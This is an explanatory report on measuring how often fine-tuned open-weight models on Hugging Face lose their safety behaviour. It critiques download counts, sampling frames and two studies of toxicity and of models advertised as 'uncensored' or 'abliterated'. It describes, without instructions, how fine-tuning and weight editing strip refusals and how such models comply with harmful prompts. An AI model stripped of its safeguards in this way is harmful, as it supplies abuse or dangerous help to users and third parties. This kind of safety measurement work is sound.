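# Estimating how common unsafe behaviour is among publicly hosted fine-tuned models

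## What is being counted, and as a share of what

A large language model is a program that writes text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it without the developer's knowledge and alter it. These are called open-weight models, and two well-known families are Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

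Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first train it on raw text, which produces a pretrained model that writes fluently but doesn't consistently follow or refuse instructions. They then train it further to answer questions and to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or for abuse aimed at an ethnic group. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it further. A law firm might fine-tune a chat model on contracts, or a hobbyist might use fantasy novels. The original is the parent model, and the result is a fine-tune. Many people upload their fine-tunes to a hub, a public website that hosts model files for download, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Each upload has its own page, called a repository, which usually holds one model.

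Some people fine-tune a model specifically so that it stops refusing requests, and they advertise the result. In late October 2026, several of the trending uploads on Hugging Face's *Models* page had "Uncensored" in their names. A fine-tune can also end up less safe than its parent by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca, a popular and harmless collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

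*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief on that work, concluded that "most fine-tuning tends to remove the underlying safety guardrails" of such models. The experiments don't support a claim about most fine-tuning, because the researchers tested only their own fine-tunes of two models, made from a handful of datasets with training settings they chose. The results prove that harmless training can weaken refusals, but not how often it has done so among the models other people have uploaded. Estimating that requires a defined population of models, a rule for what counts as a loss of guardrails, and a way of picking which models to test.

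### The population on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers the records of all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time of its snapshot. By late October 2026, Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models.

Uploaders can tag a repository with the name of its parent model. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees and found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, so about a tenth of the models on the hub were fine-tunes with a recorded parent. The true number of fine-tunes is higher, because those uploaded without the tag look like models with no parent.

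The trees are mostly wide and shallow, though some run to nearly 40 generations. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, held 147 models over five generations. Granite had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were repackaged copies, meaning the same model compressed with no new training. Only two of the 18 had descendants, and both were fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues counted 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child among the fine-tunes. Because each fine-tune in these trees has a single parent, about 21% of fine-tunes started from a model that was itself a fine-tune. This fraction matters later, in deciding what to compare a model with.

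Models often come with little documentation. An uploader can write a model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, training and risks. About 67% of models had one, with a median length of roughly 240 words. A derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had wording that marks the text as automatically generated. Models outside any family tree lacked a card far more often than models inside one.

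Training data would be the most useful thing to know when guessing whether a fine-tune has lost its refusals, but uploaders increasingly leave it out. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to read the documentation of heavily downloaded models. If a model was derived from another, the annotators looked only for the data used to derive it. Models with named and publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Documentation is presumably at its best for popular models like these. A researcher who wants to know how a fine-tune behaves generally has to run it.

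Downloads are extremely unequal across models. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Of the 1.88 million models then on the hub, they kept the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They also listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and merged the lists, and the resulting 2,875 models accounted for 49.6%. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on the state of open source, wrongly attributes that 49.6% to "the top 200 most downloaded models", which would make the hub look more than ten times as concentrated as the paper found.

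### What a download count records

Researchers rely on download counts both to choose models and to weight them. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server counts a download for every request to certain "query files", by default a small settings file named config.json. This includes requests that only ask for information about the file, so when a program checks whether the settings have changed, that check counts as a download.

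Somebody who downloads the weights without requesting a query file also adds nothing to the count, as a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains. For GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers, the hub counts each file separately, so copying a whole repository with ten GGUF versions adds ten downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* documentation also states that the figures are not de-duplicated by user.

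Longpre and colleagues could correct for some of this because they had the logs. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also found that pre-2023 models drew a disproportionate share of traffic from automatic processes. The software project vLLM, for example, downloads a small Meta model named OPT-125M every time it runs its routine tests, and the downloaded copy gets little use afterwards. To correct popularity rankings for this, they counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. Researchers outside the company have only the public counter, so they can apply the age cut only roughly and can't apply the per-user correction.

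The public download counter is also unstable. In June 2026 a user reported, in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that the all-time total for Qwen3.5-4B had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue. Published summaries differ by far more. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report by Hugging Face, 85.6% of 2.96 million repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads in August 2026. That leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more, half the number that Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier under a stricter count. Since lifetime totals should only rise, the two figures must rest on different counting rules unless many well-used models were deleted, and the gap is not good evidence of a trend.

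Even a perfect download count would record only transfers, not use. One downloaded copy may never be run, while another serves thousands of customers a day. Longpre and colleagues call download metrics "at best proxies for real usage", which seems right.

### Two definitions of prevalence

Let N be the number of fine-tunes in the population. For each fine-tune i, let Y_i equal 1 if the model departs from its parent, meaning that its measured safety differs from the parent's by more than a stated threshold, and 0 if it does not. Prevalence is the plain average:

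P = (1/N) × (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_N)

Every fine-tune counts the same here, whether it has ten million downloads or none. The download-weighted version multiplies each Y_i by that model's share of downloads. If d_i is the number of downloads of model i and D is the total for all N models, then:

P_D = (d_1/D) × Y_1 + (d_2/D) × Y_2 + … + (d_N/D) × Y_N

P describes what people upload, and P_D describes what people fetch. A hub that wants to know how many repositories it would have to review needs P. Somebody who wants the chance that a random download of a fine-tune delivers one that departs from its parent needs P_D. A little algebra connects them:

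P_D = P × (average downloads of the departing models ÷ average downloads of all models)

P_D equals P only if departing models are, on average, as popular as models overall. If they are five times as popular, P_D is five times P.

An invented hub with 1,000 fine-tuned chat models shows how far apart they can drift.

| Group | Fine-tunes | Downloads of each | Fine-tunes that depart |
|---|---|---|---|
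| Popular | 10 | 10,000 | 6 |
| Obscure, parent recorded | 590 | 10 | 39 |
| Obscure, parent not recorded | 400 | 10 | 60 |

There are 105 departures among 1,000 models, so P is 10.5%. The departing models account for 60,990 of 109,900 downloads, so P_D is 55.5%. Someone could report either number as "the share of fine-tunes that are unsafe". P_D is also more sensitive to labelling errors on popular models. Each popular model accounts for about 9% of all downloads, so mislabelling one moves P_D by about nine percentage points and P by a tenth of a point.

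### Choices that change the answer

The value of N depends on the unit counted. The hub counts repositories, many of which hold repackaged copies. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself had published 54. Suppose users of the invented hub convert one of the six popular departing models into 50 other file versions and upload each separately. Counting repositories would then give 155 departures in 1,050, or 14.8%, while counting distinct models would still give 10.5%, because nobody has trained a new model.

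Copies also complicate the weighted figure, since people often download a model only in repackaged form. Three accounts that specialise in repackaging took more than 22% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues recorded for models less than a year old. A study that drops the copies should add their downloads to those of the fine-tune they copy, or it will undercount that fine-tune's use. It should not credit them to the original model at the root of the tree, as Longpre and colleagues do with all downloads of derived models for some of their analyses. That method makes sense for measuring a company's reach, but in a safety estimate it would count an uncensored model's downloads as downloads of the safer model it was derived from.

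Adapters are hard to classify under either scheme. An adapter is a small file of trained changes that a user loads on top of the parent model. Making one involves new training, and the combined model can behave as differently from the parent as any other fine-tune. But uploaders tag adapters separately, and Laufer and colleagues left them out of the 191,072.

The estimate also depends on which kinds of model are included in the population. Hugging Face hosts image generators, speech recognisers and a great many embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines and do not generate text. Text generators accounted for only about 22% of downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues annotated, and an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, had the most recorded children in the snapshot of Laufer and colleagues. A chat model's descendants may not be chat models either. Across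 all the family trees in that snapshot, parent and child had different recorded tasks in 23% of cases. It is meaningless to ask whether a photograph classifier still refuses to write malware. Keeping such models in N and scoring them all zero would push P towards zero without any model having become safer. Fine-tunes of pretrained models pose a subtler problem. Their parents were not trained to refuse, so there was little safety to lose, and a study that mixes them with fine-tunes of chat models will report a lower prevalence than a study of chat-model fine-tunes alone.

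A researcher can also measure against a fixed standard and ignore the parent. For example, a model might fail if it answers more than 20% of harmful requests. The Llama model of Qi and colleagues would pass after its training on Alpaca, at 16.1%, even though its rate had risen about fiftyfold, and their GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail at 31.8%. A fine-tuned model at 41% would also fail, even if its parent was at 40% and fine-tuning had barely changed the rate. A fixed standard suits someone deciding whether to use a model. Comparison with the parent isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which is what "departure" refers to in the definitions above.

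However, this comparison can miss unsafe behaviour in the one fine-tune in five that descends from another fine-tune. If someone trains an uncensored model on cookery, the result may answer every harmful request it receives and still match its parent perfectly, so Y_i is 0. Comparing each model with the original at the root of the tree would catch this case, but it would also attribute the earlier removal of safeguards to the cookery fine-tune.

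The share also depends on whether the rule counts changes in both directions, because fine-tuning sometimes makes a model refuse more. A rule that counts only changes for the worse gives the share of models that have become less safe. A rule that counts any change beyond the threshold instead helps show whether one can assume that a fine-tune behaves like its parent. It will nearly always give the larger number, partly because chance measurement error can push a model over the threshold in either direction.

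### The list a sample comes from

Nobody can test three million models, or even every chat fine-tune among them. Researchers instead test a sample drawn from a list called the sampling frame. The chance that a given model in the population enters the sample is its inclusion probability. Selection bias arises when models that behave unsafely have a higher or lower inclusion probability than other models, and the researcher treats the probabilities as equal.

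On the invented hub, a researcher tests the ten most downloaded fine-tunes and finds that 60% depart. This figure is correct for those ten models, and it is close to P_D because they account for 91% of all downloads. As an estimate of P, it is nearly six times too high, because the other 990 models could not be selected. To avoid that error, a colleague lists all 600 fine-tunes with a recorded parent and draws 100 at random. But 45 of the 600 depart, so her estimate will centre on 7.5% when the truth is 10.5%, and a larger sample will only bring it closer to 7.5%. Her list excludes the fine-tunes without a recorded parent, which depart more often in this example.

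Weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection if those chances are known. Suppose a third researcher tests all ten popular fine-tunes and a random 99 of the 990 obscure ones. She should expect about 16 departures among 109 models, or 14.6%. Because each obscure model had a one in ten chance of selection, she can count each one she tested ten times, and her expected estimate is then 10.5%. Weighting cannot correct for models that had no chance of selection, and any sampling frame built from a public site leaves out models that their makers have deleted or kept private.

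The effect of leaving models out of the sampling frame depends on which prevalence the researcher wants to estimate. The cutoff of 200 downloads that Longpre and colleagues used removes about 55% of the models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. If the same proportions held among fine-tuned chat models, and a team tested every model above the cutoff without error, it would know P_D, the share of downloads that go to unsafe models, to within 2.4 percentage points, whatever the untested models were like. But P, the share of models that are unsafe, could still lie anywhere in a range 55 points wide.

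## Testing the most downloaded fine-tunes for toxicity

A team that can test only a dozen models will usually start with the ones people download most. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) did this in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, an early study of fine-tunes that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They measured toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful text, and compared each fine-tune with its parent model.

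The researchers began with six small chat models, two generations from each of three developers: Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. For each one, they searched the hub for derived models and sorted them by downloads over the past month. They excluded repackaged copies, which made up many of the top results, and models not available through Transformers, a widely used software library, then chose two from the rest. The most popular of the remaining models were often tuned for a language other than English or to refuse less.

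The 12 chosen fine-tunes had 63,944 downloads in total in the month before 23 September 2024. That is high for fine-tunes, but their six parent models had 7.8 million downloads in the same month.

### Prompts, classifier and comparison

Each model received 2,400 prompts, 2,000 of them from *RealToxicityPrompts*. To build this collection, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API, a free Google service that rates how toxic a text is. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands, which made abusive sentences far more common than they are on the web, and cut each sentence in half. The model gets the first half and writes a continuation.

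Hawkins and colleagues drew 1,000 of these prompts at random and another 1,000 from those with a "severe toxicity" score above 0.75. The last 400 prompts came from a different benchmark, with 100 each on race, age, gender and religion.

The models wrote one output per prompt, of at most 50 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so 50 tokens are about three dozen English words. The test would miss any abuse that came later in a longer answer. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next token every time, which makes the outputs repeatable but shows only a model's most likely reply. Gehman and colleagues instead sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded whether at least one was toxic. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts. The rates below are much lower partly because each model produced only one output per prompt.

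A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, then gave each output a score from 0 to 1. Outputs above 0.5 counted as toxic, and a model's toxicity rate is the share of its outputs that did. The classifier came from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), for which trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries over four rounds, many of them designed to trick the current version of the classifier. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* lists it as the default tool and gives its definition of hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as ethnic origin or religion. Perspective's definition of toxicity is broader and includes any rude comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. So the researchers picked the severe prompts with a measure of rudeness and scored the outputs with a measure of hate.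 Heavy swearing aimed at nobody in particular should count as toxic under Perspective's definition but not under the classifier's.

Using a downloadable classifier for the outputs has turned out to be a good decision, because Perspective's scores have changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescoring the outputs of every model in a well-known benchmark with a newer version of Perspective changed the models' ranking. In the same work, rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts collection cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Nobody will be able to rescore anything with Perspective after 31 December 2026, its last day of service according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.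 The 1,000 severe prompts still depend on old Perspective scores, but parent and fine-tune were given the same prompts, so this affects the rates themselves more than the comparison between the two models.

To judge whether two models differed, Hawkins and colleagues used the raw scores instead of the 0.5 cutoff. They assumed each model's scores follow a t-distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution) with its own mean μ. They then computed a range of plausible values for the difference μ₁ − μ₂ and called the difference credible if that range excluded zero. They preferred this to a standard significance test because, with thousands of outputs, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, and because a cutoff discards information.

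However, the method may miss a change confined to the worst few per cent of a model's outputs. A heavy-tailed distribution treats a few extreme values as outliers and gives them little influence on the mean, and in this data the extreme values are the toxic outputs.

### The twelve fine-tunes and their parents

The table gives each model's toxicity rate over all 2,400 prompts, with the changes in percentage points.

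| Parent | Parent's rate | Fine-tune | Fine-tune's rate | Change | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | chat_uncensored | 10.0% | +3.7 | 1,257 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3% | chat-hf-guanaco | 6.0% | −0.3 | 640 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | Chinese-Chat | 5.5% | +1.4 | 41,263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | SauerkrautLM (German) | 4.0% | −0.1 | 8,293 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | SFT-D1_chosen-orca | 6.7% | +5.6 | 276 |
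| Gemma-2B | 1.1% | customer-support | 2.4% | +1.3 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | abliterated (uncensored) | 0.8% | +0.2 | 1,187 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | EZO-Common-T2 | 0.4% | −0.2 | 1,813 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | Moxoff ORPO | 10.0% | +6.5 | 3,082 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | alpaca-style | 3.9% | +0.4 | 16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | ITA (Italian) | 4.8% | +0.9 | 5,629 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | Borea-Jp (Japanese) | 3.6% | −0.3 | 424 |

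Toxicity rose most in a Phi-3 model from a company called Moxoff, from 3.5% of outputs to 10.0%, or from 84 toxic outputs to 241. The model's name includes "ORPO", a method for training a model to prefer some answers over others, but nothing in the name suggests a more abusive model. A Gemma fine-tune named after an instruction dataset was six times as toxic as its parent. The "abliterated" Gemma-2, one of the two models whose makers had set out to weaken refusals, produced 18 toxic outputs, only slightly more than its parent's 15.

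None of the 12 uploaders had published safety results, so a user choosing among these models could have judged their safety by little more than their names.

Overall rates can also hide increases on some kinds of prompts and decreases on others. The guanaco version of Llama-2 looks slightly safer overall than the original model, but its toxicity rate rose from 7.8% to 10.5% on severe prompts and fell from 15% to 3% on prompts about gender.

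### Toxicity and refusal are different quantities

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the two uncensored models may have diverged because their makers used different data, though they note that the documentation doesn't settle this. A simpler possible explanation for the Gemma model's result is that the test hardly measures what the model's maker changed. Most of the prompts are half-sentences from the web, which contain no request to refuse. A model that never refuses can still complete them politely if polite text is its most likely output.

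The classifier also misses unsafe answers that contain no toxic language. If a user asks for working malware and the model politely supplies it, the answer should score near zero, as a refusal would, because it contains no hate. A model's compliance rate, the share of unsafe requests it answers, could therefore go from 0% to 100% with no change in its toxicity rate. The toxicity rate can also rise without a change in compliance, if a model keeps refusing every request for malware but starts completing web sentences with slurs.

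The two overlap in places. A chat model may decline to continue an abusive sentence, and if fine-tuning removes that behaviour, its toxicity rate should rise. This could explain why the uncensored Llama-2's rate on the severe prompts rose from 7.8% to 15.9%. The pretrained Llama-2, which never had safety training, scored 15.2% on the same prompts. The uncensored model's maker may have removed most of the effect of the chat model's safety training, although a model trained directly from the pretrained version would score about the same.

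The share of fine-tunes with raised toxicity is therefore not an estimate of the share that no longer refuse harmful requests. These figures also can't be compared directly with those of Qi and colleagues, who measured responses to such requests.

### The same parents after harmless training

Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned the six chat models themselves. They used Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers from the company Databricks that covers tasks such as summarising and answering questions and has no intentionally toxic content. They made one pass over the data with LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

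| Parent | Pretrained version | Chat version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic, by 2.5 to 7.7 points. The exception was Llama-2, which already had the highest rate. (The paper's text gives its fall as 0.1 points, but the results for the separate prompt sets add up to the 5.8% shown here.) For Gemma-2-2B, one pass of training on harmless data undid nearly all of the improvement from Google's own training.

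Hawkins and colleagues offer two explanations for future work to test. Models may forget their safety training, in which case their rates should move back towards those of the pretrained versions. Or they may pick up the style of the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should have similar rates. The results slightly favour the second explanation. The chat models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the Dolly training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Gemma-2B's rate also ended almost four points above its pretrained version's, which forgetting alone wouldn't explain. Six models and one dataset are too few to decide between the explanations, and other controlled experiments have varied the data much more widely.

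The Dolly results would be a poor predictor of toxicity in the community fine-tunes. Toxicity rose by at least 2.5 points in five of the six Dolly fine-tunes but in only three of the 12 community fine-tunes, even though both groups came from the same parent models.

### From twelve results to a share

Hawkins and colleagues did not publish a prevalence, so the figures below are this report's own calculations from the paper's tables. A fine-tune counts as a departure here if its toxicity rate is more than one percentage point above its parent's. Five of the 12 fine-tunes (42%) qualify: the uncensored Llama-2, Chinese-Chat, both Gemma-2B fine-tunes and the Phi-3 ORPO model.

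Twelve is a small number. If these models had been a random sample, the usual way to express the uncertainty would be a Wilson interval, which behaves better than simpler formulas when there are few cases. For a proportion p out of n, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 5/12 and n = 12, the interval is about 19% to 68%.

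Weighted by downloads, the five departing models make up 72% of the sample (45,942 of 63,944 downloads). Chinese-Chat alone has 65% of all the downloads, and excluding it lowers the weighted share to 21%. The weighted share therefore depends almost entirely on one model, and the Wilson interval for the unweighted share does not reflect this.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of how much information uneven weights leave in a sample. Suppose the results for the models are independent and have the same variance, σ². The plain average of n results has variance σ²/n. A weighted average, with weight w for each model, has variance σ² × (sum of w²) ÷ (sum of w)². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the size of the equally weighted sample that would be just as precise:

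effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

The formula gives an effective sample size equal to the actual number of models when the weights are equal, but about 2.2 with the download counts of these 12. A Wilson interval around 72% with a sample of that size would run from roughly 20% to 96%, so we can infer almost nothing from the weighted figure about fine-tunes beyond the 12. Leaving out Chinese-Chat raises the effective size only to 4.4, because two other models then account for most of the downloads.

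The choice of threshold matters just as much, as does the choice of prompts.

| A fine-tune departs if its rate rises by more than | Fine-tunes that depart | Share of fine-tunes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points, all prompts | 6 | 50% | 81% |
| 1 point, all prompts | 5 | 42% | 72% |
| 1.5 points, all prompts | 3 | 25% | 7% |
| 1 point, severe prompts only | 7 | 58% | 82% |
| 1 point, random prompts only | 3 | 25% | 7% |

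Raising the threshold by half a point cuts the download-weighted share from 72% to 7%, because Chinese-Chat's rise of 1.4 points falls between the two thresholds. It isn't clear that this rise is real. In the Bayesian comparison over all prompts, the plausible range for Chinese-Chat included zero, and the researchers found a credible increase only on the severe prompts. A plain comparison of the counts, 133 toxic outputs against 99, gives more support for a real difference, with a rise of between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The two methods probably disagree because of the heavy-tailed distribution described above. None of these intervals include the added uncertainty from the classifier's mistakes.

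The download weights are shaky as well. They cover a single month and leave out downloads of repackaged copies.

### What choosing by popularity can answer

There is a good case for testing popular models first, because few people will ever run the typical upload. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026, in Chinese) reports Hugging Face figures for the summer of 2026 showing that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. If the concern is what users encounter, testing an abandoned upload with three downloads is mostly wasted effort. A ranking by downloads is also public, so other researchers can see roughly where the sample came from, and no one has to list every fine-tune first. Twelve popular models were enough for Hawkins and colleagues to show what they set out to show, that widely used fine-tunes can differ from their parent models in ways their names don't indicate.

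Results from the most downloaded fine-tunes aren't enough to estimate prevalence across the hub. Top-ranked fine-tunes were almost certain to be included and almost all others had no chance of inclusion, so no weighting can turn the 42% into an estimate for the rest of the hub. The Wilson interval doesn't help, because it accounts for chance variation in a random sample and these models weren't sampled at random.

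It is also unclear whether 42% is too high or too low for fine-tunes in general. Popular uploads might come from more careful developers, which would make it too low. But some models are popular because they are uncensored, which would make it too high.

This kind of selection is best suited to estimating the share of downloads that go to departing models, but even that estimate requires the total downloads of all fine-tunes of the six parents, which the paper doesn't give. If the 12 models accounted for half of that total, the departing models among them would make up 36% of all downloads and the others 14%. The remaining downloads could all be of departing models, or none of them could be, so the true share could be anything from 36% to 86%.

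Taking two fine-tunes per parent represents every parent equally, which is useful for comparing families, but it doesn't necessarily select the most popular fine-tunes. One of those chosen, a Phi-3 model, had only 16 downloads a month. That is surprisingly few for the second choice from a parent with 2.4 million, and the paper doesn't specify whether the two choices were always the top two left after filtering. The range of parents is also out of date. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, models based on Alibaba's Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the hub, 4.7 times as many as the Llama repositories, but none of them are among the 12 fine-tunes.

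## Two counts of models advertised as uncensored

Another way to find models worth testing is to search Hugging Face for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards, such as "uncensored". This takes almost no effort and finds obscure uploads as well as popular ones. Two studies have used such searches to count uncensored models. One found 8,608 repositories and tested 20 models, while the other found 12,360 repositories and didn't test any.

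### What the search terms matched

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched repositories' names, tags and model cards for 18 terms. Some plainly refer to removing refusals, such as "uncensored", "decensor" and "abliterat*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. (Makers call a model "abliterated" when they have edited its weights directly to suppress refusals.) Others are vaguer, including "unlock*", "unsafe", "freed", "jailbreak*" and "roleplay". Sokhansanj then removed models whose labels showed that they don't generate text, such as image generators and speech recognisers, and kept the doubtful cases. At the cutoff of 9 September 2025, 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts remained.

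The paper treats all of these as models whose makers probably meant to weaken their safeguards, but no step checked this. The filter tested only whether a repository seemed to hold a text generator. A role-playing model may be good at staying in character and still refuse everything its parent model refuses. The term "unsafe" would also match a safety model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe ones.

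The search term "freed" probably also caused false matches based on spelling alone, because it appears in the account name FreedomIntelligence. Any text generator on that account could match the search, whether or not it was uncensored. The account ranks eleventh by number of repositories and ninth by downloads in the charts of the largest accounts in Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint. Another account, AlignmentResearch, ranks sixth by repositories. Safety researchers have good reason to mention jailbreaks and unsafe prompts in their model cards, and a keyword search can't distinguish those cards from ones advertising an uncensored model.

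The 8,608 repositories also include many copies. At least 4,609 contained GGUF files, and the account with the most repositories, mradermacher, had 1,593 of the 8,608 and mainly repackages other people's models. Sokhansanj grouped the repositories by model family but did not merge copies of the same model, so the total counts repositories rather than distinct models.

All the repositories together had 43.1 million recorded downloads, with no figure available for 837 of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular chat model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million. Downloads were very uneven across accounts, too. The top five accounts had 60.6% of the total and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the first of these figures for "the top 5% of providers", which would be about 65 accounts.)

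### How 20 models came to stand for 8,608

Running thousands of models was not feasible, so Sokhansanj wrote a rule to pick 20. It kept repositories that looked modified and could run on a personal computer, and dropped those in a format for Apple machines, which would mostly duplicate others. A script then ranked the remaining models in each family by size, with a bonus for any released in the previous six months, and took the top one. The 20 highest-ranked of these made up the sample. The script must have defined "family" narrowly, because 10 of the 20 have "Qwen" in their names.

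Sokhansanj argues that the sample supports general conclusions about uncensored models because it covers the main families, sizes and file formats, but its coverage of sizes is poor. The most common size in the dataset is about 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), with roughly 1,750 repositories. Ranking by size passes over these models whenever their family includes a bigger one, and the smallest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Sokhansanj reports that size made no systematic difference to compliance, but this finding doesn't cover models smaller than those tested.

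The sample also leaves out the doubtful matches. Eighteen of the 20 models have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, and the other two are called BlackSheep-24B and XortronCriminalComputingConfig. None has "roleplay" in its name. So the tests show how models behave when their makers openly claim to have removed refusals, but not how many of the vaguer matches belong in the dataset.

Drawing the twenty models at random from the list would have avoided these problems without any more computing. Twenty is a small sample, but if each repository had the same chance of selection, the average result would be an unbiased estimate of the average for all 8,608.

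### What the 80% is an average of

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, drafted the test prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj used new prompts because makers of uncensored models may have trained on the public ones. The paper reports 50 prompts, but its appendix lists 49, and only 49 fits the results. With 50 prompts, every model's compliance rate would be a multiple of 2%, but one model scored 39%.

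Many of the 49 prompts are unsafe only by the standards of a particular jurisdiction. Of these prompts, 23 relate to Chinese regulation, 14 to European Union law and 12 to neither. The Chinese group includes requests for a phishing chatbot, which would be harmful anywhere, but also requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model that writes the poem gets the same score as one that helps with the phishing.

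GPT-5 classified the responses. Partial and full answers counted as compliance, and everything else counted as non-compliance, including the 3.2% of responses from modified models that were errors or gibberish. On average, the 20 uncensored models complied with 80.0% of the prompts, and five unmodified models from large developers complied with 19.2%. The unmodified models mostly complied with prompts that did not ask for plainly harmful instructions. On prompts that did, their rate was close to zero, while the uncensored models' rate was above 75%.

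The preprint reported lower figures for the same 25 models, 74.1% and 18.8%, probably because its judge was a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which matched Sokhansanj's own labels less often than GPT-5 did. The preprint's figures are still in circulation, and a 2026 study by the company 10a Labs cites the 74.1%.

The journal also published a two-page correction by Sokhansanj on 14 January 2026. Drexel University's catalogue entry for the correction doesn't describe what changed, but the catalogue's abstract for the original article still gives 80.0% and 19.2%. The headline rates are therefore probably unchanged, though catalogue entries are not always updated. It is worth checking any more detailed result against the correction before relying on it.

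The 80.0% figure is the mean share of prompts that the 20 models answered, not the share of uncensored models, or of fine-tunes in general, that are unsafe. The mean would be 80% if every model had answered 80% of the prompts, or if 16 models had answered all of them and four had refused all of them. Calculating the share of models that are unsafe requires deciding how many prompts a model must answer to count as unsafe. The preprint lists a rate for each model, ranging from 35% to 96%, and the share depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

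| A model fails if it answers more than | Models that fail, out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the prompts | 20 | 100% |
| 50% of the prompts | 18 | 90% |
| 80% of the prompts | 9 | 45% |
| 90% of the prompts | 2 | 10% |

All four shares come from the results used to calculate the 74.1% average. Each is a share of 20 models that a script picked from a list of models advertised as uncensored, so even the 100% can't be used to estimate how common such models are on the hub.

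A sample that matched the dataset would probably have a lower mean. About 57% of the repositories with an identified family were built on Llama, but only three of the 20 tested models have "Llama" in their names, and those three had three of the four lowest rates in the preprint (57%, 47% and 35%). Weighting Llama, Qwen and all other models by their shares of the dataset would lower the preprint's mean from 74% to about 60%, or to 66% if WizardLM-33B, which is also built on Llama, is counted as a Llama model. These corrected figures are rough, because three or four models are too few to represent more than 4,000 repositories. Even so, the choice of models could have shifted the result by more than the change of judge did.

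The study also wasn't designed to measure departures, because the five unmodified models are a general comparison group and most of the 20 have no parent among them. Four of the tested models have names that identify one of the five as an ancestor. In the preprint, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4% of the prompts and its uncensored descendant with 67%. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 12%, and its two descendants with 82% and 96%. An unmodified 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model complied with 41%, and its uncensored version with 59%. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, the three Qwen descendants would count as departures and the DeepSeek one, with an increase of 18 points, would not.

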